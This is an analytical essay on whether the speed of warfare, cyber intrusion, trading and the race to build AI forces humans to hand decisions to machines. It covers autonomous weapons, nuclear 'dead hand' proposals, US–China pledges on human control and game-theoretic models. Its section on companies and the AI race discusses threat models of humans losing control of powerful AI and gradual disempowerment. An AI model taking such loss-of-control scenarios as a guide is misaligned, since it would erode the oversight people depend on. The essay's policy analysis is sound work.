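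That "if" is important to the two writers. In *Speed Kills*, an earlier post on the blog Duck of Minerva, they rejected the argument that countries needed autonomous weapons because their rivals had them, since nobody had them yet. They wanted governments to ban the weapons before anyone deployed them. They also mention that autonomous weapons could destroy their owner's forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives an army its own reason to keep people involved.

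The argument does not depend on rapid arms spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race, but still lists faster warfare and the loss of human control among the risks of ordinary military competition. It adds that competitors who merely believe they are in a race may cut short the testing of their systems.

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green, also published "When Speed Kills", an article on the effects of speed, that year. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises his talk on the subject. He asked how two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices, might each affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. Faster operation does not always reduce human control. For example, radar analysis can speed up while an air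 defence crew still makes every decision it made before.

### People who stay in the loop and lose control

US policy allows AI to help people make decisions about lethal force but keeps a person responsible for them. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024) that this arrangement will break down in high-intensity war. Their title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and a friend have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they eat some of the chocolates and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor finds none unwrapped and has the belt sped up further.

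In their account, sensors, drones and networks will send officers more decisions, and more complicated ones, than they can handle, and the officers will have no way to slow the flow. Each late approval will make the next recommendation more out of date. To clear the backlog, officers may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what is in them, accept each one without checking it, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. A person is still formally in the loop, but the machine is making the decisions, including some that its designers never meant it to make.

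Hill and Gerras support this with accounts from Israeli intelligence officers who used Lavender, an AI system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One said that after each target there were "another 36,000 waiting". Another spent 20 seconds on each and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

These accounts are good evidence that people stop checking when the queue is long enough, but the army's own software created the queue, not an enemy deciding faster. A commander could have shortened it or given the officers more time. Hill and Gerras's argument requires a war in which commanders can do neither. They say the developments leading to such a war are well under way, but they do not estimate how quickly anyone would have to decide.

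Hill and Gerras argue that a slow person does more harm to an army than delaying individual shots. The delays and shortcuts can disrupt everything else that depends on the system's timing, so that the army loses both the battle and real human control. An army whose own weapons run at machine speed would face this problem even if no rival had removed people first. In the last essay of the series, Hill and Gerras (2024) call military AI with the power to decide inevitable and ask the United States to prepare for it, partly through arms control.

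### Cyber defence

Work made an exception for cyber warfare, where the evidence that people are too slow is strongest. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the intruder's move to a second machine. In its 2026 threat report, the company put the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes a year earlier, and the fastest at 27 seconds.

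An average intruder therefore takes about as long to spread as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. An analyst who is already watching could stop that intruder, but might not manage it in the middle of the night with dozens of other alerts open. Nobody could investigate and respond in 27 seconds. Once intruders have spread, they may be able to steal data or shut down systems, and the defender has to search many machines instead of one.

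Here the attackers' speed has been measured, whereas Saxon and Work were predicting what a future enemy would do. The defender also doesn't need to guess whether a rival will remove people from its decisions, because the attack is too fast for a person to answer either way. But the defender usually hands over only a small decision, such as disconnecting a laptop or locking an account. A person can reverse it in the morning, so an employee loses a few hours' work if the software is wrong.

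Software that strikes back at the attacker's network is much riskier. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn that autonomous cyber tools, including defensive ones, might "stumble into" sensitive parts of an enemy's military networks during a crisis and provoke escalation. The speed of a 27-second intrusion is a good reason to let software disconnect a computer, but it does not show that software must also be allowed to retaliate.

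### The flash crash

The usual illustration of what may happen when both sides delegate decisions to machines comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by two American market regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster, and prices fell further.

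The Dow Jones index dropped almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. Futures prices began to rise after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Share prices soon recovered much of their losses, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

Altmann and Sauer add a smaller case from 2011, when the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. The biologist who noticed it worked out that one seller's software set its price at 0.998 times a second seller's, while the second seller's software set its price at 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Each pricing rule was sensible on its own, but neither seller had foreseen how the two would interact.

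The military equivalent is what Scharre calls a "flash war". Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close to each other in a crisis. Sun glare looks like a rocket's flame, and one swarm's software must evade or fire within a split second or risk losing its drones. Its response then triggers the other swarm's. In the Cold War false alarms they cite, people had at least ten minutes to check. In the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer argues that no military could test such an encounter in advance, because each side can test only its own software.

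A stock exchange can halt trading, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers, as an article in Foreign Policy (2018) pointed out. Altmann and Sauer trace the difference to authority, since an exchange can impose one set of rules on all its traders and nobody can do that to states. The circuit breaker in 2010 was automatic, so it depended on a pause agreed beforehand rather than on a person watching. Two governments might program limits into their own weapons, but each would have to trust the other to do the same, and nobody could undo the damage afterwards.

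The rise of high-frequency trading is better evidence than the crash that speed forces people to delegate, because the crash mainly shows what can go wrong after they have delegated. A dealer who posts prices for buying and selling shares loses money if the market moves and a faster trader accepts an old price before the dealer can change it. Dealers who updated their prices by hand repeatedly lost money this way, so they automated or gave up. But speed was an advantage partly because of the exchanges' own rule that, at a given price, the first order to arrive trades first.

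### Nuclear command

In an August 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", the American nuclear deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an "automated strategic response system" based on AI, which would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. They worried that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave American leaders much less time to respond than the missiles the command system was built to detect. They called this "attack-time compression". If it went far enough, an attack could kill the leaders before they had recognised it, made a decision and sent an order.

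The name comes from the Soviet Perimeter system. According to former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, Perimeter was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. It would act only after sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff had failed, and even then it would pass the decision to officers in a bunker. Lowther and McGiffin, by contrast, wanted a system that could keep up with a faster attack.

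In their version, a country that responds too slowly could lose its ability to retaliate, and with it the power to deter an attack. They argue that weapons are shortening warning time, and their argument does not depend on a rival handing its decisions to machines. Even if a Russian president spent a week deciding whether to attack, the American president would have only the missiles' flight time in which to answer. They assume, without proving it, that the order to retaliate has to go out before the attack lands. If someone with authority to launch survived and could still reach the submarines, the order could wait.

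Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green start with a conventional war. An autonomous aircraft may react faster than a piloted one, and if thousands of such advantages add up, one side may conduct the whole campaign faster than the other can follow. The slower government may then fear that it will lose before it realises it is losing. If it also fears for its nuclear weapons or its survival, it may automate more of its launch procedure, put its forces on higher alert, give field commanders authority to launch, or plan to strike first.

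Automated launch procedures and higher alert would both make launch on warning easier, though the paper does not name it among these measures. Fear of losing a conventional war quickly could therefore bring back reliance on launch on warning, which American officials spent decades trying to avoid.

The paper's central claim is that countries will take more risks with automation if they are less sure that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. The United States has little to gain from an automated launch because its submarines could survive a first strike. Chinese officials, by contrast, reportedly worry more about their warning systems missing a real attack than about false alarms. China is investing in AI partly to help its troops recognise and respond to an attack sooner.

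Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green doubt that AI will make survivable forces much easier to destroy, because an attacker would have to hit a whole submarine fleet almost at once. Cheap underwater drones that might search for the submarines have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and cannot send much data through water. But a government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed may still put its missiles on alert. Their argument is weaker when it moves from faster aircraft to faster campaigns, because they don't show how an advantage of seconds in single fights becomes one of days in a war. They also accept that automation could give leaders more time by sorting information faster and keeping communications working.

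### Companies and the race to build AI

Writers on the risks of advanced AI apply the argument to companies as well as armies, and warn that the loser may be humanity as a whole. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared the process to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that companies and armies that give AI systems more authority will tend to outdo those that give them less. Those that fall behind will copy the winners or disappear, so authority will pass to machines even if nobody wants it to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, described the military form of this process, in which AI speeds up the fighting and commanders then need more AI to keep up.

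A slow company loses customers and investment, which is less final than losing a war but can happen every day. Hendrycks explains well how delegation might spread from one competitor to the next. He assumes that a company spends more on human oversight than it gains from it. That may be true of a firm that writes advertisements, but a bank could lose its customers if its unsupervised software lost their money.

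*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, relies less on speed. In their account, AI systems may replace people because they are cheaper and better at the work as well as faster. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did most of the work and fighting, governments would have less reason to listen to people, and people would have less power to make them. A country that kept its citizens in these roles to protect them might fall behind countries that did not.

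In this account, human influence shrinks through many small replacements, each of which looks sensible to the person who makes it. No general or chief executive has to hand over a major decision. The argument depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in nearly every role, and on countries failing to agree on limits.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race between the United States and China to speed up the automation of warfare. Leaders would then have less time to decide in a crisis, and some might be tempted to give AI control over nuclear launches. Several governments have promised not to do this, but Rendall and his co-authors are not sure that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They think weaker states that are losing ground would be the most tempted.

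The other kind of haste is the race to build the most capable AI first, which could take years. A developer who is behind saves time by doing less safety research and testing. People might then lose control of a powerful AI system without having decided to delegate anything to it. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and write that officials who cannot bear to fall behind a rival might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

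Some writers believe that the first to build an AI far more capable than people could dominate the world, so a country would lose much more by being slow in this race than in a battle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this in 2024 as a reason to race. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of its lead to slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. But in a close race, it would have no lead to use this way.

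Both the warning and the case for racing assume that the winner would gain a lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputed. A rival might steal the technology, and the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superhuman AI could overcome every measure a country might take to protect its nuclear weapons.

They also question whether China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superhuman AI before the United States does. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who attributes the story of a Chinese race for dominance almost entirely to people and organisations connected with the United States, many of them in the technology industry. But China may still feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United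 States is racing.

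## The argument that speed does not compel it

According to the speed argument, faster rivals will force governments to hand decisions to machines, whether or not governments trust them. Critics mostly accept this for parts of conventional war. They deny that it holds for nuclear weapons, because a government whose forces can survive an attack loses little by letting people take their time to decide.

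### Who gains most from an automated response

Horowitz gives the fullest version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), which builds on his 2019 paper with Scharre and Velez-Green. He argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less willing it will be to put unreliable AI into its nuclear systems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two governments each put the chance of a nuclear attack in any year at one in a thousand. Each thinks that losing the power to retaliate would be as bad as starting a war by mistake. The first expects to lose that power in 2 per cent of attacks if it waits for a human decision, and the second in 80 per cent. If an automated system would always preserve that power, the first government should accept it only if it launches by mistake less than once in 50,000 years.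 The second can accept a system that does so once in 1,250 years, or forty times as often. The first government would be exposed to those mistaken launches however cautious it was about its own system.

Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might find automation tempting for this reason. He sees a similar temptation for Russia, whose conventional forces are weaker than America's. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, and Russian sources have speculated about nuclear bombers without crews. By contrast, when the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the bomber force said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

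Russia is also a problem for the theory. It has submarines, mobile missiles and deep shelters, yet it is the country best known for automating part of its nuclear response. Its leaders may have lacked confidence in these forces, but without separate evidence of what they believed, the theory could explain any choice after the fact. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, gives another explanation in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He thinks Russian leaders did not trust their own people to carry out a launch order, especially if an attack had killed those at the top. Such distrust is a reason to automate no matter how slowly the enemy decides.

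Horowitz admits that the evidence is thin. Militaries have only begun to use modern AI in nuclear work, and he doubts that anyone can yet make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

How much a state relies on a machine also depends on how good people think the machine is. Horowitz divides the life of a new technology into three periods by the gap between its reputation and its performance.

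In the first period, people expect too much of the machine. They use it for tasks it cannot yet do and stop looking for its errors, so automation bias does the most harm in this period. In 2003, for example, crews of the American Patriot air defence system trusted its identification of friend and foe and shot down friendly aircraft. In the second period, disappointment and accidents lead people to trust the machine less than its performance warrants. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though faster breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. In the third period, which Horowitz calls calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

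Too little trust in a nuclear warning program can be dangerous, because officers may ignore it when it correctly spots a false alarm. But Horowitz allows that trusting it slightly too little may be a useful safeguard against trusting it too much. He also expects an intermediate pace of AI progress to be the most dangerous, because militaries may be enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before researchers have fixed its faults. If AI improves quickly, they will get reliable systems, and if it improves slowly, they will not deploy it.

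Calibrating trust in software may be especially hard in nuclear warning. Drivers learn how far to trust a navigation app by sometimes ending up in the wrong place. There is no large record of nuclear attacks, so engineers must train warning software on simulations, and officers could use it for decades without learning whether it would recognise a real attack. Each time a military replaces the software with a newer model, some of its officers' experience with the old one no longer applies.

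If Horowitz is right, the enemy's speed only partly explains how much a state delegates to machines. A state may delegate too much out of enthusiasm even when no rival is forcing it to, or refuse to delegate when doing so would help.

### Whether AI will expose submarines and mobile missiles

Horowitz's argument depends on states trusting their survivable forces, and AI might undermine that trust by finding hidden weapons. On land, drones could watch mobile missile launchers for long periods while software combined their pictures with other intelligence. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could report passing submarines. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives submarine tracking as his first example of how AI could make a disarming attack more likely.

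Horowitz replies that finding a launcher is much easier than destroying it. Suppose a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile lands fifteen minutes after a drone spots the launcher. By then the launcher may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. If software saves five minutes of analysis, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres, but the missile still takes ten minutes to arrive. The attacker has to solve this problem for nearly every launcher at once, while the defender is trying to hide them.

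Armed drones already circling nearby would shorten the delay more than faster analysis would. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that such weapons might one day replace US nuclear warheads for some targets. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) reports that in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American drones hunted for hidden Iranian missiles and tried to destroy them before they could fire. That effort went on for months, whereas a first strike against a nuclear power would have to succeed almost at once.

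Horowitz still doubts, as he did in 2019, that underwater drones with small batteries could track submarines. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrows, would require so many sensors that progress in AI alone would not be enough.

An attacker must also find all the submarines, or nearly all. If it has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each of four submarines, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all four only 41 per cent of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design. The chance of destroying all four could then be much closer to 80 per cent.

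The former officials disagree about how soon this might happen. Vaddi does not think the oceans are close to becoming transparent. McGuire is "profoundly worried" because AI is good at picking faint signals out of noise, and he would not count on submarines staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. He would still build America's new class of missile submarines but plan for the possibility that an enemy could find them.

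Horowitz concedes that the danger will grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers predicted, on average, that software would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. AI was doing such research within ten years. This is a good reason to distrust predictions about what software cannot do, but a weaker reason to expect transparent oceans. As Lin points out, AI is still subject to the laws of physics, and better software does not increase the capacity of an underwater drone's battery.

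### Leaders who want to keep the decision

Leaders also have political reasons to keep launch decisions for themselves. Horowitz cites Dan Reiter's *Untied Hands* (2025), which argues that leaders avoid binding themselves so that they can control how far a conflict escalates. A machine that launches by itself removes that control when a leader may most want to wait or negotiate. American policy on launch on warning fits this pattern, since presidents kept the option for decades but refused to commit to using it.

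Singer goes further and predicts that no government will give a machine the decision to launch. He argues that politicians who rise to national leadership trust their own judgment and would not let software choose even a Supreme Court justice. He also thinks that what AI does best is of little use in nuclear war. In the first four weeks of the Iran war, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped to sort through hundreds of thousands of moving parts. Nuclear targets, by contrast, are usually large, and planners choose most of them in advance.

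Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of them for a project to use AI in nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence of the military's general priorities, though a government might well keep such a project out of published requests.

Horowitz and Singer seem to disagree about dictators. Singer thinks dictators are even less willing than elected leaders to let anyone else make an important decision. Horowitz thinks they may welcome AI because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. Both can be right if a dictator keeps the decision to launch but automates the steps that follow, as McGuire's explanation of the Russian system suggests.

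American specialists have shown little support for automating the launch decision. When Lowther and McGiffin proposed an automated response system in 2019, the sceptics included the director of the Pentagon's AI centre, according to CSIS. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, judges in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the risks of reducing human involvement in a launch probably outweigh the benefits. Lin writes that nobody has made a serious proposal to give a computer the decision, so he presumably does not consider the 2019 article serious.

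A reader who commented on Singer's essay objected that the Soviet Perimeter system is a precedent for automating retaliation, even if no leader would automate a first strike. The reader also objected that a leader who would never hand over the decision might still consult an AI adviser that knew more than any human adviser and answered instantly. Singer had already addressed this second objection by arguing that leaders will not follow such advice against their own judgment. But a leader with ten minutes to decide may not have formed a judgment before hearing the advice.

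### Time saved and deadlines chosen

Faster machines can relieve pressure on people as well as create it. Horowitz suggests that software which recognises a launch sooner could "buy back" time for whoever has to respond. In the American timeline, detecting the attack, checking the warning and briefing commanders take about ten of the thirty minutes before impact, and the president has about ten more. If software halved the first stage, the president would have about fifteen. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient, which would give a leader less reason to hurry.

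Extra minutes are useful only if people can use them to discover a mistake. Lin cites an American false alarm in 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. The tape imitated the data of a real attack, so an AI that combined all the sensor readings would almost certainly have reached the wrong conclusion, only sooner. Faster warning could also make launch on warning seem more practical, leading a government to rely on it more and put off protecting its weapons.

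Lin's main reply to the speed argument is that the deadline comes from a country's posture, meaning the weapons it has, how it commands them and how it plans to use them. An American president has to decide within minutes because missiles in silos may not survive an attack. If all the missiles were on submarines, the same warning from the same software would not create that deadline. Lin notes that a country could remove this danger on its own by giving up its silo-based missiles, though he does not say whether it should.

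Singer is more concerned about the enemy's weapons. He argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave a leader less than ten minutes to decide. He would rather see governments limit these weapons than ban AI launches that nobody intends. A country with warning satellites may lose less time than he suggests, because most of these gliders launch on rockets, whose heat the satellites can detect even if radar picks up the glider late.

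Lin's argument works where a government can wait until after an attack to respond, but not every government is free to choose a slower posture. American law now requires 400 land-based missiles. A poor country may be unable to afford submarines that are hard to find, and if its enemy is next door, it may have only a few minutes' warning. These are the vulnerable states that Horowitz worries about. A better nuclear posture also doesn't help a warship under missile attack or a company facing an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds.

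Rivals might also agree to slow down together. Henry Kissinger, who in 1975 preferred to keep Moscow uncertain about launch on warning, later argued for this in a book with Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. According to Gardels in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, they wanted the major powers to develop accepted ways of "maximizing decision time" in a crisis, so that people could make irrevocable decisions at a human pace.

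### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons, but the wording of their commitments varies.

| Commitment | What it keeps in human hands | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Which warning and planning tasks are critical |
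| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons | What control requires in practice |
| France, 2022 | Actions critical to its own nuclear decisions, in wording close to the American | Which actions are critical |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice, planning and carrying out the order |
| United States and China, 2026, as the US treasury secretary described it | Human involvement in major military operations | What counts as major, and what the human must do |

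The American commitment began as a minor addition to a policy review. McGuire recalls that when he suggested it at the White House in 2021, Pentagon officials replied, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He thinks the commitment went through partly because the officials had more pressing concerns. His account supports the critics' claim that officials felt no pressure to automate a launch. It also makes the pledge weak evidence of restraint, since the Pentagon was giving up something it did not want.

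American diplomats then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls this an agreement and a sign of growing international consensus. Vaddi, who worked on the policy, says "I wouldn't call it an agreement" and describes it as only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting. Singer thinks the statement was easy to reach because neither leader would have considered letting AI decide.

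Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed a broader principle in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said in the same interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a general to order an attack and let drones choose every target.

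In the same sentence as the first version, Bessent added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which is closer to the second. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

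### What happens before and after the decision

A government could keep its promise to leave the launch decision to a person and still automate almost everything else. Lin imagines software that collects data from satellites and radars, concludes that an attack is under way and confidently recommends a response to the president. No person checks anything before the recommendation arrives. The president still makes the decision but has no independent information to check the recommendation against.

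During the Cold War, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase also meant that people checked and analysed the information from the warning systems and dealt with technical faults. The American pledge of 2022 could require this, because it covers actions "critical to informing" the president. The Biden–Xi statement does not require it, because it mentions only the decision.

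AI is already part of the work that precedes a decision. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to analyse large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed this makes possible may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. A president who has a few minutes to choose between prepared options depends heavily on the people or systems that prepared them.

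The promises are also vague about what follows a launch order. McGuire wants a human to make the first decision to use nuclear weapons but expects people to delegate many later ones, and thinks AI might make some of them. Vaddi imagines a president approving a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region carrying it out without further approval. The United States has no such nuclear weapons today. Congress has asked for more than the Biden–Xi statement requires. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Vaddi notes that Congress referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions, which suggests that commanders below the president would have to act too.

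### Whether anyone could check

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they cannot show what software a computer is running. Inspectors inside a command centre would need to examine the code, and a government that wanted to cheat could easily disguise what the code did. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* is more hopeful. It argues from the history of arms control that limits on AI may be possible in some cases, under the right conditions, and that governments can improve the chances by talking more now.

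Verification matters less if each government has its own reasons to keep the promise. A president who wants control over the American arsenal will keep people in the launch process whether or not China does. A promise not to use AI to hunt for enemy submarines would be different, because each side would gain by breaking it in secret. Vaddi says the United States prefers its rivals to have secure forces in peacetime but would want to be able to find those forces in a nuclear war, so it would not give up the means of finding them.

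For this reason, Lin has more confidence in what governments do with their own systems. He suggests that they use AI first where mistakes do little harm and where people have time to review the results and can tell whether the machine was right. Predicting when a part will fail meets all these conditions, but judging whether an enemy intends to attack meets none.

### When a promise becomes expensive

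None of these promises has faced a serious test. A pledge is easy to keep while leaders have no wish to automate a launch, but they could come to want automation in a crisis if they believed that an attack would leave nobody alive to give the order. Horowitz expects the states least confident of surviving a first strike to be the least willing to sign such pledges. He gives North Korea, Pakistan and Russia as examples of states that might be tempted by automation, and none of them is among the four governments he lists as having made a pledge.

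A state that is secure today may also lose confidence. Vaddi thinks that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. Suppose reports of a new sensor lead the secure government in the example to put its chance of being disarmed while it waits at 40 per cent instead of 2. It could then justify a machine that launches by mistake once in 2,500 years instead of once in 50,000, even if the sensor did not work. It could instead spend the money on better hiding places or more secure communications, but these might take years to build, while new software might be ready much sooner.

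## Whether the AI argument has the same structure as Schelling's

Schelling's warning-system argument and the speed argument both end with two sides using faster procedures than either would like. Schelling's argument starts from exposed weapons, which make it urgent to recognise an attack, while the speed argument starts from a rival that decides faster than people can.

How closely the AI argument matches Schelling's depends on who is competing and over what. Competitions differ in whether anyone gains by striking first, or only by reacting or adopting a technology sooner, and in whether each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. They also differ in whether speed reduces accuracy, and in whether the slower side has something like a survivable force, which would let it take its time.

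| | Is there a gain from striking first? | Would each side hold back if sure of the other? | Does speed cost accuracy? | Counterpart to survivable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear warning** | Yes, if the enemy's weapons are exposed | Yes, from attacking; not always from delegating | Yes, and one mistake may start a war | Hidden submarines, secure communications |
| **Battlefield weapons** | Yes, in each exchange of fire | Often in a crisis, not in a war | Yes | Distance, cheap and numerous weapons |
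| **Cyber defence** | Only for the intruder | No, the intruder wants to attack | Yes, but people can undo most mistakes | Offline copies, divided networks |
| **Competing firms** | No, only from adopting sooner | Not if delegating alone pays | Yes, if people catch costly errors | Cash reserves, long contracts |
| **Race to build advanced AI** | Perhaps, from finishing first or from sabotage | Disputed | Yes, through less testing | The ability to catch up |

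### Nuclear warning

In the next table, which uses invented numbers, countries A and B each let either people or a machine decide whether to launch on warning. In every 1,000 crises, each country attacks 10 times for reasons unrelated to any warning. It also launches on a false alarm once if people decide and six times if a machine does.

When B attacks, A loses missiles kept in silos 80 per cent of the time if people decide and 10 per cent of the time if a machine decides. It loses missiles kept at sea 10 per cent of the time either way. A's penalty is one point for each war and another point each time it loses its missiles. This scoring leaves out the rare crisis in which both countries attack.

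| A relies on | B relies on | Cost to A, missiles in silos | Cost to A, missiles at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Machine | People | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| People | Machine | 39.8 | 28.6 |
| Machine | Machine | 33.6 | 33.6 |

If the missiles are in silos, each side does better with a machine whatever the other does. Both therefore use machines and lose 33.6, when they would have lost 30.8 if both had relied on people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Schelling called the outcome of his warning-system model. If A's missiles are at sea, A does better to rely on people whatever B does.

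The speed argument about nuclear weapons is closer to the warning-system model than to the better-known spiral of fear. In the spiral, each side attacks because it thinks the other is about to. In the table, neither government has to believe an attack is coming soon. Each chooses a procedure, perhaps years before any crisis, and accepts more mistakes in return for a better chance of responding in time.

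But the two arguments differ on the effect of a rival's speed. In the table, B's machine harms A only through its extra false alarms. If it raised no more false alarms than people do, A would be as well off as if B had kept people. A would still want a machine to protect its silos, whether or not B had one.

The effect can even reverse under Schelling's formula. In the earlier example of slow and fast warning systems, with h at 1.5, a side facing a slow rival does best to be fast. But if the rival's system becomes fast without losing accuracy, the same side does better to stay slow (0.905 against 0.891), because its mistaken attacks would now rarely catch the rival unprepared.

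The case for automating a nuclear response therefore depends on how fast an attack would arrive and how much it could destroy, and a rival's faster decision-making is not in itself a reason to automate. Lowther and McGiffin's case for an American "dead hand" at least starts from a relevant concern, faster missiles. Robert Work's worry that a rival will be more willing to delegate decisions to machines applies to nuclear warning only if the rival's machines make more mistakes or help it to attack.

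Moving missiles to sea works even if only one country does it. Reassurance can also work, but the countries have to reassure each other about attack rather than about software. Suppose that better relations halve the number of deliberate attacks, from 10 to 5 in every 1,000 crises, while the missiles stay in silos. A now does better with people if B relies on people (16.8 against 17.6) and with a machine if B relies on a machine (23.1 against 25.8). This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a believable promise to keep people in charge would be enough to stop both countries from switching to machines. At the original level of danger the same promise would fail, because A would want a machine even if it were certain that B had none.

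### Weapons in battle and intruders in a network

On a battlefield, a rival's speed does direct harm. In the earlier duel, the machine usually beat a more accurate officer by firing first. If both sides use machines, neither is faster, and both shoot at the wrong target more often. But neither can go back to officers alone without losing most of its fights. This pressure doesn't depend on fear of a surprise attack, since the war has begun and both sides already want to shoot.

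Before a war, two swarms of armed drones that meet in a crisis are much more like the householder and the burglar. Both governments may prefer peace, but whichever swarm fires first has an advantage. Schelling questioned whether a rational person would respond to danger by becoming slightly more likely to shoot, but a program can easily do this. Its designers may set it to fire on less evidence of an attack as the other swarm comes closer. If both sides' designers do this, the programs will behave like Schelling's nervous men. The spiral is then the better model, and the outcome depends on how strongly each program reacts to the other. Engineers can limit that reaction in advance, unlike the reaction of a frightened person.

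Keeping the swarms far apart would give people time to check, and so would using expendable weapons. A commander with 1,000 cheap drones can let the enemy destroy 50 of them while an officer looks at the evidence, but the captain of a single expensive warship cannot wait for the first missile to hit. Armies therefore have some choice over how much speed they need, although less than a country with missile submarines has.

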